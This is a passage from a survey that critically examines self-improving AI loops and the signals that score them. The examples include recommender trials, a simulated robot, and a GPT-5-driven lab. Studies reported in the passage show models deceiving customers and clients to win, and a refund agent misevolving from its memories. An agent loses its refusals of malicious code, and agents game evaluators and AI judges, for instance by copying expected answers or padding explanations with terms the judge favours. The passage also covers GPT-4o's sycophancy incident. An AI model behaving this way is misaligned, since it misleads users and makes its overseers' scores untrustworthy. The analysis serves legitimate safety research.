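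A shorter test would often lead to the wrong decision. If the same site compared the versions for one day and accepted any rise, it would reject this improvement about 30% of the time and accept an equally large deterioration about as often. Requiring an immediate gain also blocks useful maintenance that leaves the count unchanged, as well as changes that temporarily lower performance, like the two among the ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent.

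One solution is to run two loops at different speeds. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at YouTube, where Google's Gemini models propose changes to the software that ranks videos. The fast loop trains candidates on logged data and scores them with quick proxies, such as how well they predict past behaviour. The slow loop chooses the most promising candidates for live experiments, which take days or weeks. The slow loop also limits how far certain other measures may move.

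Both loops read a shared journal of past results, so the fast loop can avoid kinds of change that scored well on logged data but failed with real users. The proxy also has to suit the change. Prediction error is a fair way to compare two network designs trained towards the same target, but not two definitions of the target, because each definition changes what counts as an error. The system uses other measures to compare definitions.

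Google reports that several of the resulting changes went live at YouTube, though this is the company's account of its own product. The recommender improves, while the agents gain a longer journal to consult but don't rewrite themselves. Trials remain a bottleneck even with two loops. *RecHarness* (2026), which proposes a rival method, points out that every edit to a recommender needs a costly and noisy trial, and argues that letting a language model choose freely what to try next wastes many trials.

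### A robot that never stocked the fridge

Simulators remove much of the delay, and an agent can't change their results by arguing either. Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, tested the limits of this approach with a simulated household robot. Language-model agents wrote the robot's programs and skills and could install outside models for jobs such as recognising objects. People could repair the evaluators, tests and memory around the agents but weren't allowed to write any skills. The main task was to move mustard and mayonnaise from a counter to the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about fifteen steps.

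The evaluator, unlike the robot, could read the exact position of everything in the simulation. It judged each step and gave a short diagnosis when one failed. A proposed change first had to fix the recorded failure it was meant for. It was then tested against the old version on new scenes and on a task that the agents never saw. A round took one to three hours, or longer if the agents were looking for new models.

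After 123 rounds, the robot had attempted the fridge task 486 times and never succeeded. It also failed all 256 attempts at a simpler task, moving an item to a cabinet. On the easiest task, moving an item to the sink, it succeeded in 14 of 230 attempts, and in nine of those successes an earlier step had failed. In many of the successes, the robot dropped the object and it happened to land in the sink. The simulator correctly recorded that the object was there, but a loop that learned from these successes would be learning from chance outcomes.

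Over the same period, the tests accepted 57 changes to the robot's skills. At least one, a search skill, was a real achievement. The condiments start out of view, and at first the robot confidently picked out similar visible objects instead. After people corrected the evaluator so that it reported that the target wasn't visible, the agents asked for a model that chooses where to look, found a bug in the one they received and built the search skill around it. By round 16, these failures had disappeared.

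An error in the evaluator caused one of the clearest failures. The evaluator counted an object as within the robot's reach if it was within 0.85 metres of the base of the arm. The agents learned to park the robot with the object right at that limit, where the robot couldn't grasp it, and 276 recorded successes fell between 0.849 and 0.850 metres. The error was in this simple rule, added to interpret the simulation, and not in the simulated physics. The agents also had a description of the robot that left out its ability to raise its torso and understated the speed of its base by a factor of more than 20.

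The length of the task made improvements hard to detect. If step *j* becomes more reliable by Δp, the chance of completing the whole task rises by

(chance of reaching step *j*) × Δp × (chance of completing the steps after it)

If a task has 15 steps and each works 80% of the time, the robot completes the task in 3.5% of attempts. Even improving one step to 95% raises the completion rate only to 4.2%, and detecting that difference reliably would take about 13,000 attempts with each version. Wang's system usually made four attempts per task in a round. Scoring individual steps avoids this problem, but only for steps the robot reaches. In the later rounds, it failed the first step of the fridge task 57% of the time and got past the fourth in under 3% of attempts. Of the 57 accepted changes, 51 concerned perception, which is where most tasks begin. An improved grasp in round 118 worked better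 than the old one, even on the unseen task, but none of the next 60 attempts at any task succeeded.

The simulator's results also did not always repeat, because the recognition models' outputs and the contact between objects varied from run to run, even from the same starting conditions. When the old and new versions of a skill gave different results on a new scene, the later tests ran both again, and 16 of the 36 differences did not reproduce. A gate based on a single comparison would therefore often have accepted or rejected a new version by chance.

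The agents finally stopped making progress when the robot had to identify "the top shelf". The recognition models could find shelves but not tell which was the top one, so the agents wrote geometric rules to work it out. The resulting skill grew to about 3,000 lines. In 27 attempts to fix one problem recorded in two scenes, the rules always worked in one scene and never in the other. A small vision-language model identified the shelf correctly in all four images that Wang tried. The agents installed models of this kind only after a person suggested it, and the robot's skills never called them.

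Wang concludes that the agents were rarely the bottleneck. The sphere and the missing torso are good evidence that the surroundings limited the robot, but this was a single run with no comparison, and a better agent might have questioned its recognition models sooner. People also switched the agents to a different underlying model partway through. Although outcomes were measured automatically, people had to keep the measurements reliable, and they made 113 repairs to the evaluators, tests and memory, about two for every accepted change.

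The robot was tested only in a simulator, so even if it had stocked the fridge, the result would not have shown whether its skills work in a real kitchen. Other groups have had more success with physical robots. Wang cites ENPIRE, in which coding agents reached near-perfect success on real tasks requiring dexterity. ENPIRE includes machinery that resets the scene and checks the result after each attempt, and real-world measurement requires this kind of investment.

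### A laboratory as the evaluator

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out and the results guide the next choice. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) lists several such laboratories that involve language models, including one that uses measured reaction yields to set the conditions of the next reaction. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, February 2026) describes the largest recent example, in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried to make proteins more cheaply.

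The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed plates of tiny reactions, with 78 recipes in four copies on each plate. Robots mixed the ingredients, left them for about 20 hours and measured the fluorescence of the test protein. The data then went back to GPT-5. Over six months the laboratory completed six rounds, with thousands of recipes in each, whereas Wang's study had many rounds with only a few attempts in each. Running many reactions at once makes up for some of the delay when a measurement takes a day.

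The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein and yielded 3.04 grams per litre, compared with $698 and 2.39 grams per litre for the best published recipe. The sixth-best of the recipes the team retested still cost only $470 per gram, so luck in picking the winner doesn't explain the improvement.

How much of the saving came from GPT-5 is much less clear. The $698 is another laboratory's published figure, so differences between the laboratories may account for some of the gap. The cost per litre of reaction fell from $1,676 to about $1,283. Cell extract and DNA made up over 90% of the old cost, so more than half of that saving must have come from using less of them. The laboratory's standard procedure, not GPT-5, set both amounts. GPT-5's choice of the other ingredients accounts for more of the increase in yield than of this saving, though people helped with the yield too.

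Performance jumped clearly in the fourth round. OpenAI points out that GPT-5 had by then received a computer, a web browser and relevant papers, including the one with the record recipe. But the team had also improved the cell extract and the DNA, and the study does not separate the effects of these changes. It also does not compare GPT-5 with an ordinary optimisation program given the same number of reactions. The recipe and the laboratory setup improved, but GPT-5 was not a self-improving agent, although it had more data to read in each round.

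Measurements from an instrument can be as noisy as those from a simulator. In the first plates, the standard deviation among copies of the same recipe was sometimes over 40% of their average. After people changed some of the stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, the typical standard deviation fell to 17%. Averaging four copies halves that to 8.5%. Even then, the best of 4,000 equally good recipes would appear to yield about 30% more than the average because of noise, so the team was right to retest its leading candidates.

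In the first three rounds, the study also had another language model, playing a senior scientist, score GPT-5's designs before the laboratory ran them. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores, and results kept improving in two later rounds without scoring. The team could not show that the scores helped it pick better designs.

Laboratory experiments carry physical risks that text tasks don't. A wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). Software therefore checked every plate before the robots made it, but two faulty designs out of 480 still got through. In one of them, a unit-conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose, which wasted a plate and a day.

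The search measured protein directly, but even this was a proxy, because the measurements came from very small wells and the headline results come from two-millilitre tubes, where the reactions get more oxygen. Of the six finalists, the recipe with the lowest cost in tubes had the lowest yield in the wells, so ranking them by well yield alone would have put it last. The team also tried one of the finalists on twelve other proteins. Only six reached yields that a standard laboratory test could detect, and anyone who wants to make the others cheaply may have to run the search again.

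## Signals from approval, sales and winning

Customers, voters and readers decide partly on the basis of what the agent tells them, whereas a laboratory instrument that measures protein can't be persuaded. Even if a company counts its sales exactly and keeps the agent out of the sales database, the agent can still raise the count by misleading buyers. An honest pitch and a false one can both produce a sale, and people may rate a flattering answer as highly as a useful one, so the goal value may rise or fall when the signal rises. Several experiments have tested which happens, mostly with language models playing the people.

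### Selling to a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The models wrote two versions of each text. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different personalities, who commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou trained the models on the versions that the majority preferred. In a second method, text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The audience's choices determined what the models learned, but the models were not self-improving agents, because this was one round of training on their weights.

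Each trained model then competed with its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the texts for misleading content. The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model was chosen 55.9% of the time.

| Task and model | Gain in share of choices | Misleading texts before | Misleading texts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
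| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78. Populist language also became more common in the campaign statements, and more of the posts encouraged unsafe behaviour.

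The clearest harm is in Qwen's social media posts, where the number with unsupported figures rose from about 17 to 49. GPT-4o checked every text three times, and the results hardly varied. The rise for Llama's sales pitches is much less certain, because it amounts to about three pitches in 1,024, and two of the three checks gave 2.54% both before and after training. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so the pressure to please an audience doesn't always lead to deception.

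The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it is. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that raised sales by 6.3%, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Only the social media figures come from a single model and method.

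Detected deception also explains little of the gain. If every misleading post by the trained Qwen model had won over the whole audience instead of half of it, those posts would have added only 2.4 of the 7.5 points. The rest must have come from something else, such as a livelier style, or from exaggerations that the check for disinformation missed. That check looked only for numbers and other quantitative claims that were absent from the source, so it would have passed an invented quotation and flagged a correct figure that the article omitted.

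### Winning contracts

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that do revise themselves. Two agents compete for a client's contract in each of 50 scenarios. In one scenario, the client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. GPT-4o plays the client, who sees only what the bidders write and never finds out whether the winner could deliver. A second copy of GPT-4o audits each statement against the bidder's true abilities.

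An agent's strategy is a piece of text in its instructions, which the paper calls a policy, π. After a bidding session, the agent reads the record τ, which includes its opponent's statements, and draws a lesson z from it in the light of a steering goal g. It then uses the lesson to rewrite the policy:

z = reflect(τ, g)

new π = update(π, z)

The neutral goal is to work out why the agent won or lost and to do better. The honesty goal is to win by being the best option, and it includes a warning that getting caught in a lie would ruin the agent's reputation. The deception goal is to win at all costs, with ethics second.

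The main experiment covered six models and all 50 scenarios, apparently with the neutral goal. Each agent rewrote its policy only once. The table shows the averages for agents whose instructions neither allowed nor prohibited deception.

| | Before | After one rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with a false claim | 88% | 94% |
| Turns with a false claim | 48% | 63% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |

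The agents were already lying in nearly nine sessions out of ten before the rewrite and lied somewhat more often after it, although Ying and colleagues describe this as the spontaneous emergence of deception. Wins rose about sixfold while the number of false claims rose by only a tenth, so the agents probably learned more than how to lie. The scenarios also encourage lying. In the online shop example, neither bidder could honestly promise what the client wanted.

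The starting figures also need some caution. They match the paper's results for single-message bids, where the share of sessions with a false claim should equal the share of turns with one. The two bidders' win rates also add up to 12% at most, although the client is told to name one of them the winner. The large jump in wins may therefore come partly from a change in the format or the scoring.

The comparison of all three steering goals used only three models and ten scenarios, and the agents' basic instructions explicitly allowed deception. With the neutral goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max made false claims in 82% of their turns. The honesty goal reduced this to about 40%. With the deception goal, Kimi K2 made false claims in 70% of its turns, the same share as after its rewrite in the main experiment, but it told 5.5 lies per session instead of 3.9.

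Even the honesty goal did not reduce every measure of deception. Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session with that goal, compared with about 3.7 with the neutral goal. The agents seem to have told more lies in fewer turns. The paper instead treats the increase as a sign that honest agents need more rhetoric to win, but it defines the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

The researchers also tested strategies learned in one scenario on nine others. With the deception goal, Gemini and Qwen won all nine contracts, while Qwen won about six with the honesty goal. Nine scenarios are too few to establish a general advantage for deception, but some advantage would be expected, because a promise to meet every requirement suits any client who can't check it, while an honest bidder has to find a real strength that matters to each client.

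### Refunds for high ratings

An agent can also pick up bad habits from ratings without rewriting its instructions. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a customer-service agent a memory of past requests, its responses and its ratings from simulated customers. The agent consulted this memory when answering new customers. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten requests.

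The agent's behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds. It then refunded a customer whose request was unreasonable, received a high rating, and came to associate refunds with satisfied customers. Its rate of bad decisions had jumped by round 60, and over time it came to prefer refunds regardless of what customers asked for. The rating could have accurately recorded how the customer felt, but it didn't account for what the refund cost the company.

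In a more controlled test, the researchers wrote the memories themselves, with three successes and three failures in each. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one, a customer asked only about the exchange policy, and the memory suggested that refunds earn high scores. Leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, made choices against the interests of the user or the company in over 60% of cases, but in none without the memory. The test measures how readily models follow misleading memories, but it can't show how often such memories arise in practice, because the researchers designed them to mislead.

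It is also unclear which ratings the agents received in the simulated conversations. One evaluator prompt in the appendix describes a customer who wants a feature the drone lacks and gives a high score only if the agent lies about it. That prompt doesn't fit the refund scenario and may belong to another run. But an agent that learned from those scores would have learned to lie because the signal directly rewarded lying.

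The study's figure for the loss of refusals comes from a separate experiment that used a coding agent and no customer ratings. The agent worked on 50 software problems for three rounds and saved lessons from its attempts. Beforehand, it refused 159 of 160 requests for malicious code (99.4%). With the saved lessons in its prompt, it refused 87 (54.4%). It produced harmful code for 20.6% of the requests, up from 0.6%.

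The lessons were about ordinary programming, so a loop can weaken a safeguard even when the agent practises nothing harmful. But the experiment doesn't show whether the lessons themselves weakened it, because the new prompt was also much longer and encouraged the agent to use past strategies to complete its task. A test with the same encouragement, but irrelevant text in place of the lessons, would have helped to separate these effects.

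### From simulated people to real ones

All three studies used language models in place of customers, voters or clients. The best evidence that the results carry over to people is a test in which El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches for 49 products. The participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost the same as the 55.9% in the simulation. The reported significance is overstated because it treats all the choices as independent, when each person made about 24 of them. Even so, the simulated audience seems to have been a fair guide to which pitches people would like.

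That result supports a claim about persuasion but provides little evidence about deception. The researchers did not test whether people preferred the misleading pitches in particular, and they tested only one model on one task. The participants spent no money and never received the products.

Ying and colleagues report that people who read 50 bidding sessions agreed with GPT-4o on the winner in 96% of them. Neither those readers nor the simulated client faced the consequences of a poor choice, such as a website delivered a week late.

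The harm also depends on how researchers build the audience. Some of El and Zou's audience members were fictional characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When the researchers instead described the audience by age, sex, education, income and location, it again chose the trained models' texts more often. On average, populist language and misrepresentation in sales again increased, while disinformation in campaign statements did not change. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The evidence that training makes texts more persuasive is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular kind of harm.

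Buyers in real markets can punish deception in ways the simulated shoppers couldn't. They can look up a claim, return a product, warn other people or buy nothing, while the simulated shoppers had to choose one of two pitches and had no way to check them. The simulations are useful for finding possible problems, but not for predicting how often those problems will occur.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. GPT-4o was not a self-improving agent, because people ran this training and approved the release.

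OpenAI's automated evaluations had found no serious problem, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the favourable results. It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

In an early assessment, OpenAI judged that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. It thought the user ratings had probably amplified the problem, but it didn't publish a comparison with and without them, so the size of their effect is unknown. The episode shows that approval from real users, measured in a proper trial, can favour a version that the company soon has to withdraw.

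### Honesty rules, later ratings and complaints

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to be honest. El and Zou's prompts already did this, for example by asking for sales pitches that stayed true to the product description, but misleading texts still became more common in most cases. The researchers did not repeat the training without these instructions, so the rise could have been larger without them. The honesty goal in *Evolving Deception* roughly halved the share of turns with false claims.

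Shao and colleagues told agents to treat their memories as references and make their own decisions. This short instruction reduced bad choices in the hand-written cases from 71.8% to 51.4% and raised the coding agent's refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, but it did not restore the original behaviour.

Instructions do not change the signal, so a dishonest text that wins still counts as a success. A gate could instead compare every factual claim in a pitch with the product description and reject any pitch that makes an unsupported one, however well it sells. This would have caught the silicone watch pitch, though none of these studies tested such a gate. It would not have stopped the refunds or the flattery, because an agent can hand out money or encourage an angry user without saying anything false.

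Another remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on feedback from simulated customers. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, for example, but have to rely on the assistant to learn which models have it. The researchers scored each purchase as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
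- otherwise, the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid

A customer who pays $1,000 when a suitable television was available for $800 therefore scores 0.8.

When customers gave ratings straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero. One assistant said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the researchers showed customers a simulated outcome of their purchase before asking for feedback, both satisfaction and the true score rose, and the assistant said that none of the televisions met the requirement. The method works because the assistant can change customers' expectations but not the television's features. Real participants in an online study also made better choices and were more satisfied when they used the assistant trained on later feedback.

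Later ratings help only if the person who gives them discovers the problem and is harmed by it. The buyer of the watch case will find out what it is made of, but someone who reads the wrong death toll probably won't check it. A customer who got an undeserved refund will still be happy a month later. The company could use profit as the signal, which would count the refund as a loss, but the agent could then score well by refusing refunds that customers deserve.

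Complaints and regret can reveal some problems that an average rating hides. Liang and colleagues recorded how often participants regretted their decisions, and a company could ask its customers the same question a few weeks after a sale. Complaints are easier to collect than reports of regret, but an agent can also suppress them more easily, by making it harder to complain or by paying people off. It is therefore safer to set a limit on complaints than to make reducing them the agent's goal.

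Even an accurate count of complaints can miss harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on simulated user feedback. The models learned to identify and manipulate vulnerable users, even when these were only 2% of all users, and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

Suppose 1% of users normally complain, and a new version raises this to 10% among the 2% of users who are vulnerable. The overall rate rises only to 1.18%, and a test would need about 52,000 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the company knew which users were vulnerable, about 100 of them per version would be enough.

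## AI judges, rubrics and self-assessment

A company that can't wait for thousands of customers to react can use a language model as a judge, which can mark every one of the agent's answers within seconds. But the judge can draw only on its training, its instructions and the text. In Park and Choi's experiment, that was enough when the output itself contained the evidence of success. Advice and legal analysis are harder to judge, because a clear answer can still be wrong in ways the text doesn't show.

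### Four ways to turn text into a number

The simplest method is to ask the judge for a single grade, such as 4 out of 5. This adds no new facts about the case unless somebody also gives the judge a reference answer or a record of what happened.

A rubric breaks the grade into written pass-or-fail criteria, like those Listen Labs uses, and software calculates

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

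Suppose a customer asks why a bill has doubled, and the rubric gives 5 points for the right reason, 3 for saying what to do next and 2 for politeness. A polite answer that gives a next step but the wrong reason gets 5 of the 10 points, a score of 0.5. A curt answer that gives only the right reason gets the same score.

Whoever writes a rubric supplies the outside information in it, and the amount varies a lot. *RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges with several kinds of rubric. For one physics problem, a criterion requires a value to lie between 0.6835 and 0.6841, so the expert who wrote it has more or less told the judge the answer. A criterion in a medical rubric is whether a reply seeks missing information instead of flatly refusing to help. A checklist for summaries, by contrast, has the same 15 yes-or-no questions for every document. When three ordinary language models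 filled it in, their shares of yes answers correlated with people's ratings at only 0.42 to 0.52.

A third method shows the judge two outputs and asks which is better. The judge doesn't have to keep to a scale, but the second output brings in no outside facts. To rank many versions, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator*, use a form of the Elo system from chess:

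expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

new rating = old rating + k × (result − expected result)

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. With k = 32, a version that beats an equally rated opponent gains 16 points, while one that beats an opponent rated 200 points lower gains about 8. The ratings only compare versions with each other, so one version will rank first even if they all give bad advice.

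The fourth method, self-agreement, scores each answer by how many of the model's other attempts match it, using no outside information. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority of five independent attempts will be right 68% of the time, but if it is right only 40% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 32%. Rewarding agreement therefore reinforces whichever answer the model already tends to give.

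### When judging is easier than writing

TechTalks' *LLM-as-a-judge easily fooled by a single token, study finds* (2025) notes that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. This is the case for using AI judges, as it is for using test suites for code. Checking is easier when the judge can look something up in the text, such as whether a summary mentions a date. The advantage is much less reliable for a sum without a reference answer, where the only reliable check may be to redo the sum. A judge that doesn't redo it has to go by how plausible the answer looks.

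Some tasks may have no single right verdict. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) contrasts summaries, where a reader could defend either of two versions, with mathematics, where one answer is correct. A judge may have good reason to prefer its own model's summary, but preferring its own model's long, wrong solution to a short, correct one is a harmful bias.

Besides the order effect that Listen Labs found, length and fluency sway AI judges, according to the survey in Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. TechTalks reports that small, meaningless additions can also trick a judge into a wrong decision.

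A model can learn to exploit such weaknesses by accident during training. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) trained a small model to answer questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. After about 400 steps, the model's judged accuracy on a separate set of factual questions jumped from about 5% to 95%. The model had learned to format its answers with headings, bullet points and bold text, and only 6.7% of the answers marked correct contained the reference answer. Other models and other mixtures of rewards showed nothing unusual, so this kind of failure is not inevitable.

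### An AI judge in production

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops that rewrote prompts for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. Wahi counts eleven failures of the signal, though the paper's labels go up to twelve, and sorts them into four classes. The table gives one example from each class.

| Source of the failure | What happened | Result |
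|---|---|---|
| The judge | Code contained passwords and silently discarded errors, which the judge called defensive | 4 out of 5 |
| The scoring software | A change deleted the judge's rubric, and the software replaced its unreadable replies with a grade of 3 | Average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the gate accepted the change |
| The reference labels | An import error marked a contract without required tax clauses as compliant | The optimiser deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's prompt |
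| Reward hacking | Agents found old result files and copied the expected answers | 47 of 47 cases, against 32 in a clean environment |

In another case, the optimiser hacked the reward without needing access to files. A judge compared the agent's explanation of each contract defect with a human reviewer's explanation. The judge favoured certain stock terms, so the optimiser changed the prompt to make every explanation begin with a preamble full of them. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects stayed the same.

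Wahi doesn't give the precision figures or the number of explanations. No test suite in the paper has a size that would produce 23.1%, so the figure may come from part of a suite, such as 3 cases out of 13. The judge was also too strict at first. It failed an agent that flagged the right clause and gave a valid reason, because its explanation lacked an expected phrase. Some of the rise may therefore be credit the agent deserved all along, and the judge's score can't show how much.

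Rewriting the judge's rubric did little to improve its accuracy. With the first rubric Wahi tested, the judge gave 25 of 54 code repositories exactly the same grade as a reference. Over the next four rounds, Wahi tried stricter definitions, limits on the grade for known defects and explicit checking steps, and the judge matched the reference on 23 to 25. In the sixth round, Wahi kept the rubric unchanged but had the judge write its reasons before its grade. Matches rose from 23 to 28, probably because a judge that grades first uses its reasons to defend the grade.

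This change takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying, but the evidence is thin. It matched the reference grades on three more repositories than the original rubric did, and 39 of the 54 reference grades came from a model that Wahi had calibrated against human graders. Tuning on a few cases also gave misleading results. One version of the prompt matched 80% of the grades on the 15 repositories used to tune it but 52% on the full set, which implies about 41% on the other 39.

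### What fixed checks caught and missed

Wahi's remedy was to give the AI judge only an advisory role. One model diagnoses the failures and another drafts a prompt change. Fixed rules then limit the number of edits and examples, check the draft for instructions to read files or run commands, and test whether the prompt still has the required output format. A third model, the Teacher, reviews the drafts that pass, but it can't overrule a rejection. The system then tests each approved change and undoes it if the pass rate falls.

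Three further measures protect the test. The agent runs without access to stored results, and the models that write the changes never see the held-out cases. Wahi also plants cases that no agent can pass without cheating, such as one that requires a full stop to count as a serious violation of the contract, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

Over about 50 rounds, these gates rejected or reversed 13 changes:

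- Six changes lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, after the Teacher had approved them.
- Three told the agent to read files or run commands.
- Two added too many examples.
- One replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder.
- One passed an impossible case by copying its answer.

The total slightly overstates how well the checks worked. The optimiser's instructions allowed three examples but the check allowed only one, so the two rejections for extra examples came from mismatched rules. The placeholder appears to be the deleted rubric in the table above, and Wahi writes elsewhere that the gate had accepted that change and only a person noticed it.

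More seriously, these checks would probably not stop the stock terms. That change was valid text and raised the pass rate, so the rule against lower scores would have kept it. Held-out cases wouldn't expose it either if the same judge marked them. The problem showed up in the agent's precision in finding defects, which stayed flat while the pass rate rose and doesn't depend on how the agent words its explanations.

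Wahi also has no fixed check to catch a judge that prioritises the wrong issues. One judge failed an agent for flagging an illegal 36-month contract term instead of a stray semicolon. The Teacher has the same weaknesses as any other AI judge. The optimiser can revise a rejected draft up to three times, so it may learn what the Teacher tends to accept.

On the largest suite, with 100 contracts, none of the checks had to intervene. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 on the 19 held-out ones, which Wahi considers good evidence that the improvement was general. But 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and repeat runs of an unchanged suite often differed by one case. Evaluation took about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing failures and writing and reviewing the change took 15,000, so the extra review added very little to the total.

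All this is one practitioner's account, based on single runs with one family of models, using software that outsiders can't inspect. It is good evidence that these failures happen, but it gives little indication of how often.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

Wahi's loops changed prompts, but researchers have also used a model's judgements to train its weights. Yuan and colleagues (2024) described self-rewarding training, in which a model generates its own rewards. Simonds and colleagues (2025) reported that a model could improve this way without reference answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured what happens to accuracy when the judge's verdict is the reward.

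Zhou trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model wrote four answers to each question and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training made it more likely to produce answers it had accepted and less likely to produce those it had rejected. Zhou ran two rounds of training and switched off the model's usual reasoning when it wrote the answers, which kept its accuracy low. A separate program compared the answers with the correct ones, but Zhou didn't use its results in training.

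| 1,319 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |

The figures after training are averages over three runs, which gave very similar results. The gap between the two rows follows from a simple identity:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

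The gap therefore can't exceed 1 − accuracy, because the judge can't wrongly accept more answers than are wrong. At 20% accuracy the gap can reach 80 points, and training took it most of the way there.

When Zhou let the model reason on a related set of problems, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was only 9 points. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but the model gave few of them. The result therefore applies most to tasks that a model usually gets wrong, which are also where people most want it to improve.

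To check that the AI judge had caused the false gain, Zhou repeated the training but rewarded the model for correct answers instead. The judge's pass rate then stayed in line with accuracy, which confirmed that the judge was the cause. But even with this perfect signal, accuracy rose by only about three points, so the judge can't have prevented much real improvement in this set-up.

Adding judges did not stop models from learning to produce wrong answers that the judges accept. Zhou had judges from three model families mark the answers, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three agreed. In one run, which used only one of the judges for training, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 44% to 55%. When Zhou used the unanimous verdict as the training signal, the share rose from 41% to 73%. Different judges favour some of the same features in an answer, so a wrong answer that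 gets past one is more likely to get past the others.

Making the judge solve the problem first made it accept far fewer wrong answers. When it was only told to recompute the answer and reject it if in doubt, the judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7% here. Zhou also used such independent solutions as the training reward, and found no false acceptances among about 380 wrong answers.

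This remedy removes the main advantage of using a judge, that judging is easier than producing the answer. It needs a judge that can already do the task and an answer that software can match exactly, so it doesn't transfer directly to advice or essays. When the reward came from independent solutions, the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

Zhou's test with program code is closer to the loops that rewrite agents, because it used selection without training. When a judge chose among 16 programs for each problem, the gap between its approval rate and the actual pass rate grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed real tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Making the judge write its own solution first narrowed the gap for an 8-billion-parameter model but widened it for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

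The damage doesn't always occur. In three of five training runs with a Gemma model, the judge's pass rate rose without a matching rise in accuracy, but in the other two the pass rate did not rise.

### Comparing versions instead of scoring them

Three papers from July and August 2026 describe ways to make AI judges useful with few labels, though all three methods still depend on some labels.

| Method | Labels | What the labels decide |
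|---|---|---|
| Pairwise validator | 12 to 30 validation cases per task | Which final prompt to report and, in one version, which prompts become parents |
| RubricForge | 111 customer-service attempts and 104 shopping attempts with known outcomes | The wording of the rubric and which draft to keep |
| RecurSE | 100 prompts with about 2.5 checked criteria each | When to stop training |

The pairwise validator is the simplest. Liu, Wang and colleagues added it to GEPA, an existing loop that rewrites prompts. The parent and child prompts each produce answers to three training examples, and a frozen language model decides which answer to each example is better. The validator accepts the child if it wins at least as many comparisons as the parent.

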